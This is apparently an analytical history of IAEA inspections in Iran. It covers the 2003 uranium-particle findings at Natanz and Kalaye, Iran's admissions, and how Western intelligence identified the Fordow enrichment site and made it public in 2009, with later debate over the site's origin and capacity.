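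Inspectors took baseline samples at the pilot plant in Natanz between March and June 2003, before Iran had fed any uranium into the centrifuges. Any uranium they found must have come from somewhere else. On 11 June the IAEA gave Iran the first results, which showed particles of highly enriched uranium. Further samples contained natural uranium, low-enriched uranium and more than one type of highly enriched uranium. The traces varied from one centrifuge casing to another.

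Brill had warned that new, declared uranium could mask traces of earlier, undeclared work. On 19 June the board encouraged Iran not to introduce nuclear material at the pilot plant for the time being. Iran put UF6 into the first centrifuge six days later, but inspectors had already taken their baseline samples.

Cleaning a building may not defeat this method, because inspectors need to find only a few particles and cleaners have to remove almost all of them, including those in cracks, ducts and the insides of machines. In Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran*, a diplomat said of later findings in the country, "There is no quantity, absolutely, only individual particles." Despite the alterations at Kalaye, the August samples contained low-enriched and highly enriched particles that did not match anything Iran had declared. The IAEA presented these results to Iran on 16 September.

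The alterations may still have had an effect, since nobody can know what the inspectors would have found in March. Moving machinery also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because contaminated equipment leaves particles wherever it goes. An official quoted in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* said that a lot of contaminated equipment had been moved around in Iran, and complained that inspectors could learn little from traces at the new locations.

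### What Iran admitted in October

On 12 September the IAEA's board gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures and cooperate fully. Iranian officials still told inspectors in early October that they had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye. On 16 October Hassan Rouhani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, promised ElBaradei a full disclosure within a week.

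In a letter dated 21 October, Iran acknowledged "a limited number of tests, using small amounts of UF6" at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report. Officials then explained that the tests had used the missing 1.9 kilograms, so the story about leaking valves had been a cover. They said engineers had first run a centrifuge with xenon, a harmless gas, in 1998, and that the last series of tests with UF6 had reached 1.2 percent uranium-235, compared with about 0.7 percent in natural uranium. On 30 and 31 October, inspectors at Natanz saw the supposedly scrapped centrifuges, which Iran had been storing in Tehran.

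The IAEA did not say which piece of evidence forced the admission, and probably no single one did. The particles alone couldn't prove that Iran had run the tests, because they might have arrived on second-hand equipment, and the missing gas could in principle have leaked. But Iran needed a separate excuse for each problem, and neither addressed the experts' objection that its centrifuges were too advanced to have been developed without testing. The board's deadline and the threat of referral to the UN Security Council also made it riskier for Iran to keep denying everything.

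The same letter disclosed a second enrichment program, which used lasers. As late as June, Iran had said that none of its laser work was related to enrichment. It now admitted to a program dating from 1991, and then to a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad, where staff had run experiments with uranium until January 2003, the month before ElBaradei's visit. They had dismantled the equipment in May and moved it to storage in another town. Inspectors who visited Lashkar Ab'ad in August, following open-source reports, saw no enrichment work.

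Iran had promised a full picture, but its October declaration did not mention its work on the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge. In a statement quoted by the IAEA (2004), ElBaradei called the omission "a matter of serious concern". Iran later said it had received the P-2 designs in 1995 but had tested no components until 2002. IAEA experts thought the work was too advanced for that to be true, according to the Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Cites Progress by Iran, but Investigation Continues*.

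### Where the particles came from

The admission did not explain the highly enriched particles. Either they had come from outside Iran, or Iran had enriched uranium beyond the 1.2 percent it had admitted and was still hiding a much more serious program.

At meetings in August, Iran had said that the particles came into the country on imported centrifuge parts, which contradicted its claim that the program was homegrown. Officials said at the same meetings that Iran had decided to start the program in 1985, 12 years earlier than they had said before, and had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. Iran had also obtained about 2,000 components from abroad. It later complained that its suppliers had sent used, contaminated parts when it had expected new ones.

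Later findings mostly supported Iran's account of the highly enriched uranium. By September 2004 the IAEA considered it plausible that the particles at Natanz and Kalaye had not come from enrichment in Iran. A diplomatic source told the Arms Control Association that particles enriched to 54 percent came from Pakistani centrifuges. Inspectors had found particles enriched to 36 percent in one room at Kalaye. These had apparently come on equipment from the former Soviet Union that had reached Iran through China and Pakistan.

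Pakistan helped test Iran's explanation. The IAEA analyzed samples from a location in another member state where Iran said the parts had been stored before delivery. The 2005 *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* credited Pakistan's active cooperation and said the results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association later said the IAEA had traced most of these uranium particles to parts that Iran had secretly bought through A. Q. Khan's network.

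In November 2005 the IAEA (2005) was still looking for the source of the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones. Lewis (2005) understood the findings to show that parts made in Iran carried mainly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both kinds. That fits poorly with Iran's explanation that the contamination came from imported parts, because such contamination should look much the same wherever it spreads. But it doesn't prove that Iran enriched further than it admitted, since the low-enriched particles could also have come from other imported equipment. A diplomat close to the IAEA had predicted in February 2005 that this question would probably never be resolved.

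### The IAEA's findings and Iran's reply

The IAEA judged Iran more harshly as the year went on. In June, most of the failures it listed concerned the 1991 uranium. In *Director General's Intervention on Iran during the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, ElBaradei (2003) summarized the board's view as being that these were failures of reporting, which Iran should correct. The November report added the centrifuge tests, the laser work and the separation of a small amount of plutonium, the other material used in bombs. It also found that Iran should have declared the test facility at Kalaye, and that a "policy of concealment" had continued until October.

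The IAEA said there was "no evidence" to date that the undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons program. But ElBaradei wrote that, given Iran's past concealment, the agency would need time before it could conclude that the program was exclusively peaceful. Most of the breaches involved small amounts of material but concerned the most sensitive steps in making nuclear fuel. The US government had said in June that it expected the evidence to show that Iran was aggressively pursuing nuclear weapons. The inspectors' findings in 2003 were consistent with that view but did not prove it.

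Iran set out its defense in the IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). It argued that the 180-day rule had not yet required it to report its Natanz plants, and that the word "concealment" was therefore "absolutely incorrect and misleading". It also said that inspectors had no mandate to judge a state's intentions, and that the board had passed resolutions against Iran before the particle analysis was complete. In Iran's view, the findings on the particles' foreign origin had proved it right.

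Iran was largely right about when it had to report Natanz and about where most of the highly enriched particles came from. But the 180-day rule applied to new plants, so it did not excuse Iran for leaving the 1991 uranium unreported, or for putting some of it into centrifuges at Kalaye and then telling inspectors that it had leaked. The November findings relied heavily on Iran's own admissions and did not depend on the origin of the particles, which the IAEA had left open.

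## Fordow, 2006 to 2009: how the site was identified and made public

Iran could not easily make bomb material at Natanz. Inspectors there would notice if operators raised the enrichment level, and if Iran expelled them, other governments would assume it was trying to build a bomb. American officials therefore expected Iran to build a second plant in secret. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), one of them said that intelligence agencies had spent several years looking for such a plant and added, "not surprisingly, we found one." The plant lies inside a mountain about 20 kilometers north of Qom, on an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Officials in 2009 mostly called it the Qom site, and it later became known as Fordow.

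With this expectation, analysts could look for a plant big enough to supply about one bomb a year but small enough to hide. The expectation could also mislead them, because people who are sure that a secret plant exists may see one in any well-guarded tunnel. The classified part of a 2007 American intelligence estimate listed more than a dozen suspect locations, according to a New York Times article in the *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009), a digest of press coverage from the US Air Force's Counterproliferation Center. Officials would not say whether Fordow was one of them.

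The NCRI had already announced in December 2005 that tunnels were being dug at Qom for an underground nuclear facility, according to a Sunday Times report reprinted in the same digest. The group said Revolutionary Guard engineers had started the work in 2000. The newspaper listed Iranian dissidents among the sources that led investigators to the plant, but the official American accounts do not credit them. If the group meant this mountain, it was right about the digging, but it may have been wrong to call the site nuclear at that date, because the start of the nuclear project is disputed.

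### A guarded mountain

In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. According to a Guardian report, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, the missiles prompted analysts to try to work out what they were protecting, and satellite images then began to show heavy excavation in the mountainside.

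Commercial images that the IAEA later acquired show building work between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. So the CIA noticed the site in the year work resumed, and had apparently missed the earlier phase or thought it unimportant. Officials who briefed the Washington Post said they had learned of the facility by early 2007, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates said analysts had watched the area for "at least a couple of years." These slightly later dates are compatible with 2006 if the agencies first noticed something odd about the mountain and only later decided that it contained a facility.

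The battery showed that the mountain mattered to Iran, but not why. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some analysts were convinced the site was nuclear, while others warned that it could be a decoy to distract the West while Iran worked somewhere else. The battery couldn't settle the question, because a decoy would need a visible one as much as a real plant would. The New York Times later reported that Western agencies had taken the site for a military storage facility. That was a natural way to interpret tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base, and it may have been close to the truth at the time. Iran has since said that it prepared the site as one of several wartime shelters for various organizations and only later gave it to the AEOI.

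More pictures could not easily settle the question, because the halls were inside the rock and analysts could not measure the floors as they had at Natanz. The agencies watched the mountain more often, but it remained one of several suspect sites. A British official compared the work to staking out a building: "You know something wrong is going on in there", but you have to wait for the evidence.

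### The British source

In April 2008 Britain told its allies that it had information from inside Iran. The New York Times' *The Secret History of the Push to Strike Iran* (2019) reported that a source working for British intelligence had discovered the enrichment plant and that Britain passed "rudimentary details" to American and Israeli agencies.

In 2023 the newspaper named the source as Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defense minister whom Iran had executed that January. Its article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued nuclear weapons*, draws on interviews with current and former American, British, Israeli, German and Iranian officials, some of them anonymous. Three Western intelligence and national security officials said that Akbari's information about Fordow was among the secrets Britain shared in 2008. Two Iranians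 with links to the Revolutionary Guard said that Iran had discovered in 2019, with Russian help, that he had revealed the site.

Akbari could plausibly have known about the plant. American officials said that Iran had kept it secret from all but the most senior people in the AEOI, but Akbari's connections were on the military side. He advised Ali Shamkhani, who headed Iran's Supreme National Security Council, and was close to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the country's chief nuclear scientist. Iran arrested Akbari in 2008 on suspicion of spying for Britain, held him for four months and released him after powerful friends vouched for him.

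Akbari's family denies that he was a spy. After the execution, Iranian state television aired eight videos in which he described how Britain had recruited him in 2004. In an audio message broadcast by BBC Persian, he said these confessions were coerced. The family accepts many of the dates and events in the videos but says the government fabricated many of the claims. Britain has never acknowledged Akbari as an agent, and a Foreign Office spokesperson declined to comment on intelligence matters.

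The videos are therefore poor evidence. Without them, the case that Akbari was the source depends on three unnamed Western officials and on Iranians close to a security establishment that had a strong motive to justify his execution. There is better evidence that Britain had a source of some kind, which The New York Times reported in 2019, more than three years before Akbari's arrest became public. Yoni Koren, who was chief of staff to Israel's defense minister in 2008, told the newspaper on the record that the information about Fordow "shocked us." He said the British had people in places where Israel and the United States had none.

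This is hard to reconcile with what TIME published in October 2009 after interviewing CIA director Leon Panetta. In TIME's version, the CIA had known about the plant for three years and worked out what it was with help from British and French intelligence, which had also been looking for it. In the New York Times version, Western agencies did not realize that Iran was turning the site into an enrichment plant until the British source told them. At the White House briefing, an official said the United States had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended the site as a secret centrifuge plant, which fits neither account well.

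The accounts mostly agree if the CIA found the site in 2006 and learned its purpose from the British source in 2008. TIME did not distinguish between knowing about the site and knowing its purpose, and Panetta refused to say how the agency had concluded that it was nuclear. If Akbari was the source, Panetta could hardly have mentioned a British agent who was still traveling to and from Iran, so his silence is not evidence against the later account. The official's "very beginning" could mean when the inside information arrived, but that is a guess.

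### From one report to high confidence

Rudimentary details from one source were not enough to accuse Iran in public. According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, an unclassified set of prepared answers, the evidence did not support high confidence until early 2009. Officials told the New York Times that their breakthrough came that spring, when they saw Iran moving equipment into the tunnels. They did not say whether a satellite or a person had seen it. Intelligence also indicated that Iran was installing the infrastructure that centrifuges need, and several sources connected the site to the AEOI. The AEOI link weakened the military storage theory, since a civilian nuclear agency has no obvious reason to run a military storage site.

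Panetta said the CIA spent the months after his confirmation seeking better intelligence, including through covert operations in the area, which he would not describe. Jacquard said doubts faded as the agencies shared their intelligence and the Americans learned more by breaking into Iranian computers. A senior intelligence official spoke of "excellent access" and several independent sources, though nobody outside these governments can check how independent they were.

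The best public sign that American officials had inside information is the figure they gave for the plant's capacity. In September 2009 they said it was for about 3,000 centrifuges, and the Guardian noted that nobody had explained how they knew. They could not have counted centrifuges that Iran had not yet installed, or measured halls inside a mountain from above. They told the Washington Post that they had a "detailed understanding of the design", which suggests that they had plans of the plant or a source who had seen them. But according to its own talking points, the government did not know which type of centrifuge Iran would install, although the New York Times reported that the plant would use Iran's older ones.

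At Fordow, satellite images showed the location and pace of construction, and inside information revealed the purpose. The images alone showed only a guarded excavation in a mountain, but without them the agencies would have had little way to tell whether Iran was actually building what their sources described. Even with both, the agencies needed about three years from when building resumed in 2006 to reach high confidence, and longer counting from the earlier digging.

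### Why the governments waited

A reporter at the White House briefing asked why the United States had not exposed the site years earlier, before Iran had nearly finished it. A senior official replied that early disclosure would have been "a terrible mistake", because the facility could still have had several uses at that stage. The governments wanted to wait until the construction left no doubt about the site's purpose. If they had revealed a half-dug tunnel, Iran could have called it a shelter and perhaps turned it into one.

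The memory of Iraq made American officials more cautious. Obama said it was important in such situations "to make sure the intelligence is right", and Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the same reason on television (Gilmore 2009, *Gates*). China also had to be persuaded. One American official said the Chinese did not want "to buy a pig in a poke."

The White House also saw the secret as leverage. In April 2009 Obama told aides that if talks with Iran began, he wanted the site discussed early. In late July he asked for a joint presentation with Britain and France, to be ready for the UN General Assembly in September. An official told the New York Times that the presentation could be used if Iran refused to negotiate, if the information leaked, or if Iran itself disclosed the site. TIME reported that the Europeans wanted to expose the plant at once and that the Americans were more patient.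 A Western diplomat told the Guardian that if the governments had gone public after Iran agreed to talks, "we would have been accused of torpedoing the process."

The Americans did not think Iran could start enriching at Fordow before 2010, which limited the danger of waiting. Revealing what they knew was also risky. Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018) relays a Yahoo News report that Iran began a mole hunt in 2009, after learning that the United States had discovered secrets of its nuclear program, probably including Fordow. Between 2009 and 2013, Iranian intelligence used Google to find the websites that concealed the CIA's messages with its agents in Iran, and so compromised the communication system.

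### The disclosure, 21 to 25 September 2009

In early September Iran agreed to meet the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in Geneva on 1 October. Iran acted before the Americans had decided when to present their evidence.

On Monday 21 September, Iran told ElBaradei in a letter that it had decided to build a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to up to 5 percent, and that the necessary infrastructure was in place. It promised more information "in an appropriate and due time." The letter was so vague that *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a U.S. State Department cable to American embassies, says only that "we assume" it refers to the site near Qom.

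IAEA officials told two of Obama's advisers about the letter on Tuesday evening in New York, where leaders had gathered for the General Assembly. Five advisers debated what to do in a hotel room into the early hours. On Wednesday Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the site. He had already met the Chinese president that week without mentioning it, and an aide informed the Chinese separately. European officials wanted Obama to accuse Iran on Thursday morning, when he was to chair the UN Security Council. The White House refused because it wanted time to brief allies and the IAEA, and because Obama did not want to distract from a resolution on nuclear weapons he was promoting there.

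On Thursday 24 September, American, British and French intelligence officials briefed the IAEA in Vienna. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* dates the briefing to Wednesday, probably by mistake. The State Department cable dates it to Thursday, and Obama (2009) said on Friday, in *Remarks With President Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Gordon Brown*, that it took place "yesterday."

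Obama, Sarkozy and Brown made the site public on Friday 25 September at a summit in Pittsburgh. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* quotes Obama as saying that the site's size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program." The IAEA confirmed that day that it had received Iran's letter, and asked for further information and access. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, invoked the 180-day rule and said Iran had given 18 months' notice. The next day Ali Akbar Salehi, by then head of the AEOI, said inspectors could visit.

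### Why Iran wrote when it did

American officials said that Iran disclosed the site because it knew the site had been discovered. At the White House briefing, one of them said that the Iranians had learned that the secret was out, and that the United States had known this before the letter arrived. But in the answers the government prepared for the same disclosure, the response to why Iran had revealed the facility at that time was "We do not know." The talking points said that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the timing.

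These statements do not quite contradict each other. The United States could have known that Iran had discovered the surveillance without knowing why it wrote the letter, and the official at the briefing said he could not speculate about Iranian motives, then suggested one. Still, the press coverage would have led many readers to think the government was more certain than it was. The journalist Gareth Porter, an early skeptic, argued in *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) that admissions and unanswered questions in the briefing itself undermined the official story.

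Reports also differ on when American officials realized that Iran knew of the monitoring. The New York Times put it in late spring, and the Washington Post in early September. If the earlier date is right, Iran waited months before writing to the IAEA, so its discovery of the monitoring does not by itself explain the timing. No official would say how Iran had found out.

Iran may have wanted to look cooperative before the Geneva talks. On 22 September, the day after the Fordow letter, it sent the IAEA a second letter with design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin, which the agency had been requesting since December 2007. According to the IAEA, Iran said in both letters that it was acting because it wanted to cooperate, not because it had to.

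But a wish to cooperate does not explain why Iran had kept quiet about Fordow until then. By its own reading of the rules, Iran did not yet have to report the plant, which it did not expect to operate until 2011. Reporting it so early makes more sense if Iran feared that someone else would announce the site first. Fear of exposure is therefore the most likely main reason, and the coming talks may have determined which week Iran chose, but the American government was right to say that it did not know Iran's motive.

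### What inspectors saw in October

Iran agreed to an inspection when ElBaradei visited Tehran on 4 October. Inspectors went to Fordow on 26 and 27 October, and Iran let them into every part of the plant. They took photographs and dust samples and compared the layout with the design information Iran had submitted the week before.

The plant had space for 16 cascades totaling about 3,000 centrifuges, but Iran had not yet installed any. Workers had put in pads for the centrifuges, pipes, cables, electrical cabinets and the traps that collect UF6, but had not connected them. A separate building held transformers and water chillers. Iran said that it planned to use its first-generation centrifuges but could reconfigure the plant for more advanced ones. It also said that no nuclear material had entered the plant. If that was true, environmental samples, which had revealed so much in 2003, could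 add little.

Several governments had given the IAEA extensive information about the plant's design, and it was consistent with what the inspectors found. This is the best evidence that the American, British and French claims of inside access were genuine, because a satellite could have shown them the utilities building but not the layout of the halls inside the mountain.

Iran said some of the equipment at Fordow had come from Natanz, and workers at Natanz were also to assemble centrifuges for the new plant. Inspectors had made 31 unannounced visits to the main plant at Natanz since March 2007, but they were checking uranium accounts, which did not cover pipes and tanks.

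The inspection confirmed what Iran was building, but not when Iran had decided to build the plant or its original purpose. The IAEA asked to see the original engineering drawings and to speak to the project manager and the designers. It also asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other nuclear plants without reporting them.

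## Fordow's origin and purpose: Iran's account tested

By the end of October 2009, inspectors had seen what Iran was building at Fordow, but they still had only Iran's word for when and why it had decided to put an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

### Iran's explanation

Iran described Fordow as a backup. In a letter of 28 October 2009, quoted by the IAEA, it said growing threats of military attack had led it to set up "contingency centers" for various organizations. Natanz was among the threatened targets, so the AEOI asked Iran's Passive Defence Organization for one of these centers, where enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. The AEOI received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007, and Iran said construction of the enrichment plant began only then.

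Iran's fear of attack was reasonable. *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* (Barzashka and Oelrich, 2009) points out that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and an alleged Syrian one in 2007. It also cites an Iranian website's argument that a protected second plant would deter an attack on Natanz, since bombing Natanz would no longer stop Iran from enriching. But a plant can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, so this argument doesn't explain why Iran kept Fordow secret.

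Iranian officials also pointed to the design of the cascades. Each of Fordow's 16 cascades was to have roughly 190 centrifuges, compared with 164 at Natanz. According to a diplomatic source quoted in Crail's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, the officials said they had changed the number to fit the available space, and that this showed the site had not originally been designed for enrichment.

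Iran's dates were not entirely consistent. According to an article by Gareth Porter for the news agency IPS (2009), Salehi, the head of the AEOI, said his agency had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008, a year later than the date in the letter. Either date supports Iran's claim that it had reported the plant early. Operation was planned for 2011, so under the 180-day rule Iran could have waited until at least the middle of 2010.

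### Whether Iran reported the plant too late

The IAEA could reject this defense without disputing Iran's dates. In the IAEA's view, modified Code 3.1 still bound Iran and required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. Iran said it decided to build Fordow in the second half of 2007, but it didn't tell the IAEA until September 2009, about two years late.

Iran's main argument for dropping the code was that its parliament had never ratified it. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, replied that parliament had not ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either. Iran had also agreed to change the arrangements several times as Natanz grew, without a vote in parliament. If the lack of ratification invalidated the modified code, it would also invalidate the 180-day rule.

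Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA later put the case differently, saying in its *Communication Dated 5 March 2014* (2014) that Iran had applied the modified code voluntarily and suspended it because of "illegal" Security Council resolutions. But Iran had accepted the code in an exchange of letters, the usual way of changing these arrangements.

The IAEA's lawyers were cautious about how serious a violation this was. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), delivered in March, six months before Fordow became public, dealt with two Iranian reactor projects. It found Iran's conduct inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the IAEA had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying Article 42 for some 22 years, so the adviser thought it difficult to say that a state following the old rule had breached the safeguards agreement itself. The IAEA used the same limited wording about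 Fordow that November.

The legal scholar Dan Joyner went further and argued that subsidiary arrangements may not be legally binding. Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, disagreed, because the safeguards agreement relies on these arrangements throughout and would mean little without them. He did, however, call it debatable whether Iran had kept its agreement. The IAEA's reading is more convincing, because Article 39 would hardly provide for changes by agreement if either side could make them alone.

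On 27 November 2009 the IAEA's board urged Iran to stop building Fordow and to explain the plant's history. Twenty-five of the board's 35 members, including Russia and China, voted in favor. Only Cuba, Malaysia and Venezuela voted against.

The start date still mattered because Iran agreed that the modified code had applied until March 2007. If Iran had decided to build the plant before then, it had broken a rule that it accepted at the time.

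### When the work began

Satellite imagery alone could not settle the date, because the two phases of building work, from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, were compatible with Iran's account of a military shelter that it later converted.

The Institute at first favored a version of that story. Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran*, compared images from June 2004 and March 2005 and found little progress between the two dates. Both images showed two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of excavated earth. By January 2009 the site was much larger. Brannan concluded that it had probably begun as one of Iran's many military tunnels and that the AEOI had chosen it for centrifuges sometime after March 2005.

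The governments that briefed the IAEA said design work on the enrichment plant started in 2006. They had described the layout correctly, which makes them more credible, but a source could have seen the plans without knowing when they were drawn. At the White House briefing in September, one official said "we know" that construction had begun before March 2007, but another declined to say when. Barzashka and Oelrich found that Fordow village's website dated the start of construction to 2006, though it put the plant on the wrong side of Qom.

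The IAEA made little progress with its requests for original drawings and for access to the designers. On 2 December Iran repeated that it had first considered the location for "passive defence contingency shelters". The IAEA replied that some of the answers were incomplete, and in February 2010 it reported that Iran had not responded to its latest request. Dated drawings were the best evidence Iran could have offered for its account. Iran may have worried that they would help someone bomb the plant, but it had already let inspectors photograph the inside.

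### The documents Israel took from Tehran

In early 2018 Israel seized part of an archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a site in Tehran. On 30 April Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of the material, including a drawing of a tunnel complex. The next day *It Fits! Qom Site Layout* (Albright and Pabian, 2018) laid the drawing over a satellite image of Fordow. The tunnels in the drawing met the mountainside where the real entrances are, and the long main hall ran parallel to the ridge.

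The Institute published a much fuller analysis the following year, after Israeli officials had briefed Albright in Tel Aviv. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) argues that Fordow began under the code name Al Ghadir as part of the Amad Plan, the military program to build Iran's first nuclear weapons. Some of the paper's evidence depends much more than the rest on what the Israeli officials said.

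| Item | What the Institute found in it | Basis for the date or content |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the Al Ghadir building site | Fordow's support buildings under construction | The Institute matched it to satellite images and dated it to 2004 or earlier |
| Tunnel drawings | Entrances that match Fordow's, and a hall 250 meters long and 13 wide | The Institute checked the match, but Israeli officials supplied the date, before about 2004 |
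| Schedule for the Amad Plan | An enrichment plant to be started in September 2001 and finished in March 2004 | A table that the Institute dates to 2002 |
| Draft agreement between the AEOI and the Defense Ministry | The ministry takes over enriching uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent | Undated; Israeli officials think it is from 2001 |
| Cascade layout | 18 cascades, with about 3,000 centrifuges in total | A drawing that Israel gave to the media, from early in the planning |
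| Planned output | 45 kilograms of weapon-grade UF6 a year | Israeli officials describing a document |

UF6 is about one-third fluorine by weight, so 45 kilograms of it contain about 30 kilograms of uranium. Albright and colleagues assume each bomb takes 15 to 20 kilograms of uranium, and at that rate 30 kilograms would be enough for one or two bombs a year.

The cascade layout is also a clue to the plant's purpose. Albright and colleagues divide the 18 cascades into two groups of six, one of four and one of two. Each higher level of enrichment needs fewer centrifuges because less gas remains to be processed. They think the two large groups would have enriched uranium from 3 to 20 percent, the group of four from 20 to 60 percent, and the last two cascades from 60 to 90 percent. This resembles a scheme used in Pakistan. In 2009 Iran declared only 16 cascades, and the two that would have produced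 weapon-grade uranium appeared to be missing. The layout does not give enrichment levels for the groups, so these levels are an interpretation of the arrangement.

Albright and colleagues estimate that each cascade in the layout had about 168 centrifuges, close to the Natanz standard. If this reading is right, the tunnels were planned around cascades of ordinary size and someone changed the number later. Iran's argument from the odd cascade size would then be much weaker.

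The Institute now considers Iran's story of a converted shelter false, though it published the opposite conclusion in September 2009. Albright and Pabian wrote in 2018 that they had "long assessed" that Fordow came out of the weapons program, but they must have formed that view after the Institute's 2009 publication.

The documents make a strong case, but outsiders cannot fully check it. The overlay shows that the drawing depicts Fordow, but it doesn't establish when the drawing was made, and by 2018 anyone could have copied the entrance positions from a satellite image. The photograph is better evidence of the date, but it shows only support buildings. The claim that Fordow was meant for enrichment depends on the papers and on the code name that connects them to the site. Israel chose which documents to show, and it wanted the United States to abandon the 2015 nuclear deal, so it had little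 reason to release anything that supported Iran's version.

Albright, Pabian and Stricker acknowledge in *Summary of Report* that Iran still denies ever designing the plant for anything but low-enriched uranium. Iran had earlier dismissed another set of documents, about alleged weapons work, as false and fabricated. The Al Ghadir papers could be forged too, but they are more likely genuine, because a forger would have had to produce a consistent set of schedules, photographs and engineering drawings.

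Even if all the documents are genuine, part of Iran's account may be true. The archive has nothing on what happened to the plant after Iran reorganized the weapons program in 2003. Albright and colleagues accept that the military later handed the site over to the AEOI, but they don't know when. Iran may have told the truth when it said the AEOI received Fordow in 2007, while hiding that the military had already been building an enrichment plant there.

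### What Iran was building in 2009

A plant that the military designed for bomb material in 2002 could have had a different purpose by 2009. The archive contains nothing on whether Fordow's purpose changed, and the Institute relies mainly on what inspectors noticed on their first visits.

According to Albright and colleagues, the inspectors saw two halls. One had piping suited to producing low-enriched uranium, as Iran had declared. In the other, workers were tearing out the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iranian officials said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger autoclaves, the ovens that heat UF6 into a gas.

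Some inspectors, including centrifuge experts, found this hard to believe from people who had already installed more than 8,000 centrifuges at Natanz. They suspected the hall was meant for weapon-grade uranium. A plant that starts with natural uranium uses large feed tanks, but highly enriched uranium must be kept in small ones, because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction. Iran would have to enlarge an area built for small tanks if it suddenly needed the hall to match its declaration.

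This account appeared ten years after the visits, and the IAEA's reports at the time did not mention it. In November 2009 the IAEA said the plant matched the design information and that workers had put pipes in place but not connected them. Albright and colleagues also say the second visit took place two weeks after the first, but the IAEA had scheduled it for the end of November, about a month after the first. The inspectors may have remembered the piping better than the date, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat their account with caution.

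The dust samples did not help to settle the plant's purpose, because a plant with no centrifuges would have had no enriched uranium of its own, whatever it was for. Inspectors did find a few particles of depleted uranium in two tanks that Iran said it had brought from Natanz. The particles resembled others from Natanz, which supported that explanation.

Some evidence supports Iran's account. An unnamed government has obtained a cascade drawing, apparently from 2007, which shows that Iran planned to produce low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues suggest that the AEOI may have prepared the drawing as a cover story, or that it had two designs and could choose between them. Both are possible, but a researcher who sets the drawing aside as a possible deception needs a reason to take the Al Ghadir papers at face value. Albright and colleagues' reason is that the drawing dates from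 the same year as Iran's false start date. That makes it suspicious, but the AEOI would also have had reason to produce a drawing in 2007 if it had taken over the site that year.

Iran then repeatedly changed its plans for the plant. In October 2009 it declared 16 cascades for uranium enriched up to 5 percent. A year later it wanted to use half the space for research on newer centrifuges. In June 2011 it said it would enrich uranium to 20 percent there, and later it said it would produce both levels. Albright and colleagues think Iran was struggling to find a civilian use for the plant. The changes fit badly with Iran's original account, since a backup for Natanz should have had a settled purpose from the start.

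### What 3,000 centrifuges are good for

American officials emphasized Fordow's size. The U.S. government judged that 3,000 centrifuges could not produce enough fuel for a nuclear power reactor. Natanz, which it described as large enough to refuel Iran's reactor at Bushehr regularly, was designed for 54,000, 18 times as many. But 3,000 could produce about one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. At the White House briefing, an official estimated the output at "a bomb or two a year" and called the plant "the right size" for that.

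Oelrich and Barzashka agreed that Fordow was too small for a commercial plant, but thought it was also too small to be much use for weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* summarizes their argument. According to Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, their argument relied on the claim that Fordow would need roughly a year to produce enough material for one bomb. The American government's estimate was almost the same, so the two sides disagreed less about Fordow's output than about whether one bomb a year was worth having.

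Others doubted that Fordow could do even that. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that at the rate Iran's centrifuges were then working, 3,000 of them would need two years for one bomb and ten for a minimum arsenal of five. In *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, Albright and Brannan (2009) argued that Natanz's performance at the time was a poor guide, because Iran was learning from experience and would run its next plant better.

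The estimates also depend on what goes into the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the plant would produce less than 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, not enough for one bomb. Starting with uranium already enriched to 3 percent would roughly triple the output. Under the draft agreement in the archive, the AEOI would supply this enriched uranium. But after 2003, inspectors were watching Iran's only known source, at Natanz. Iran would have needed a secret supply, or would have had to take the uranium from Natanz and finish the bomb material before anyone could stop it.

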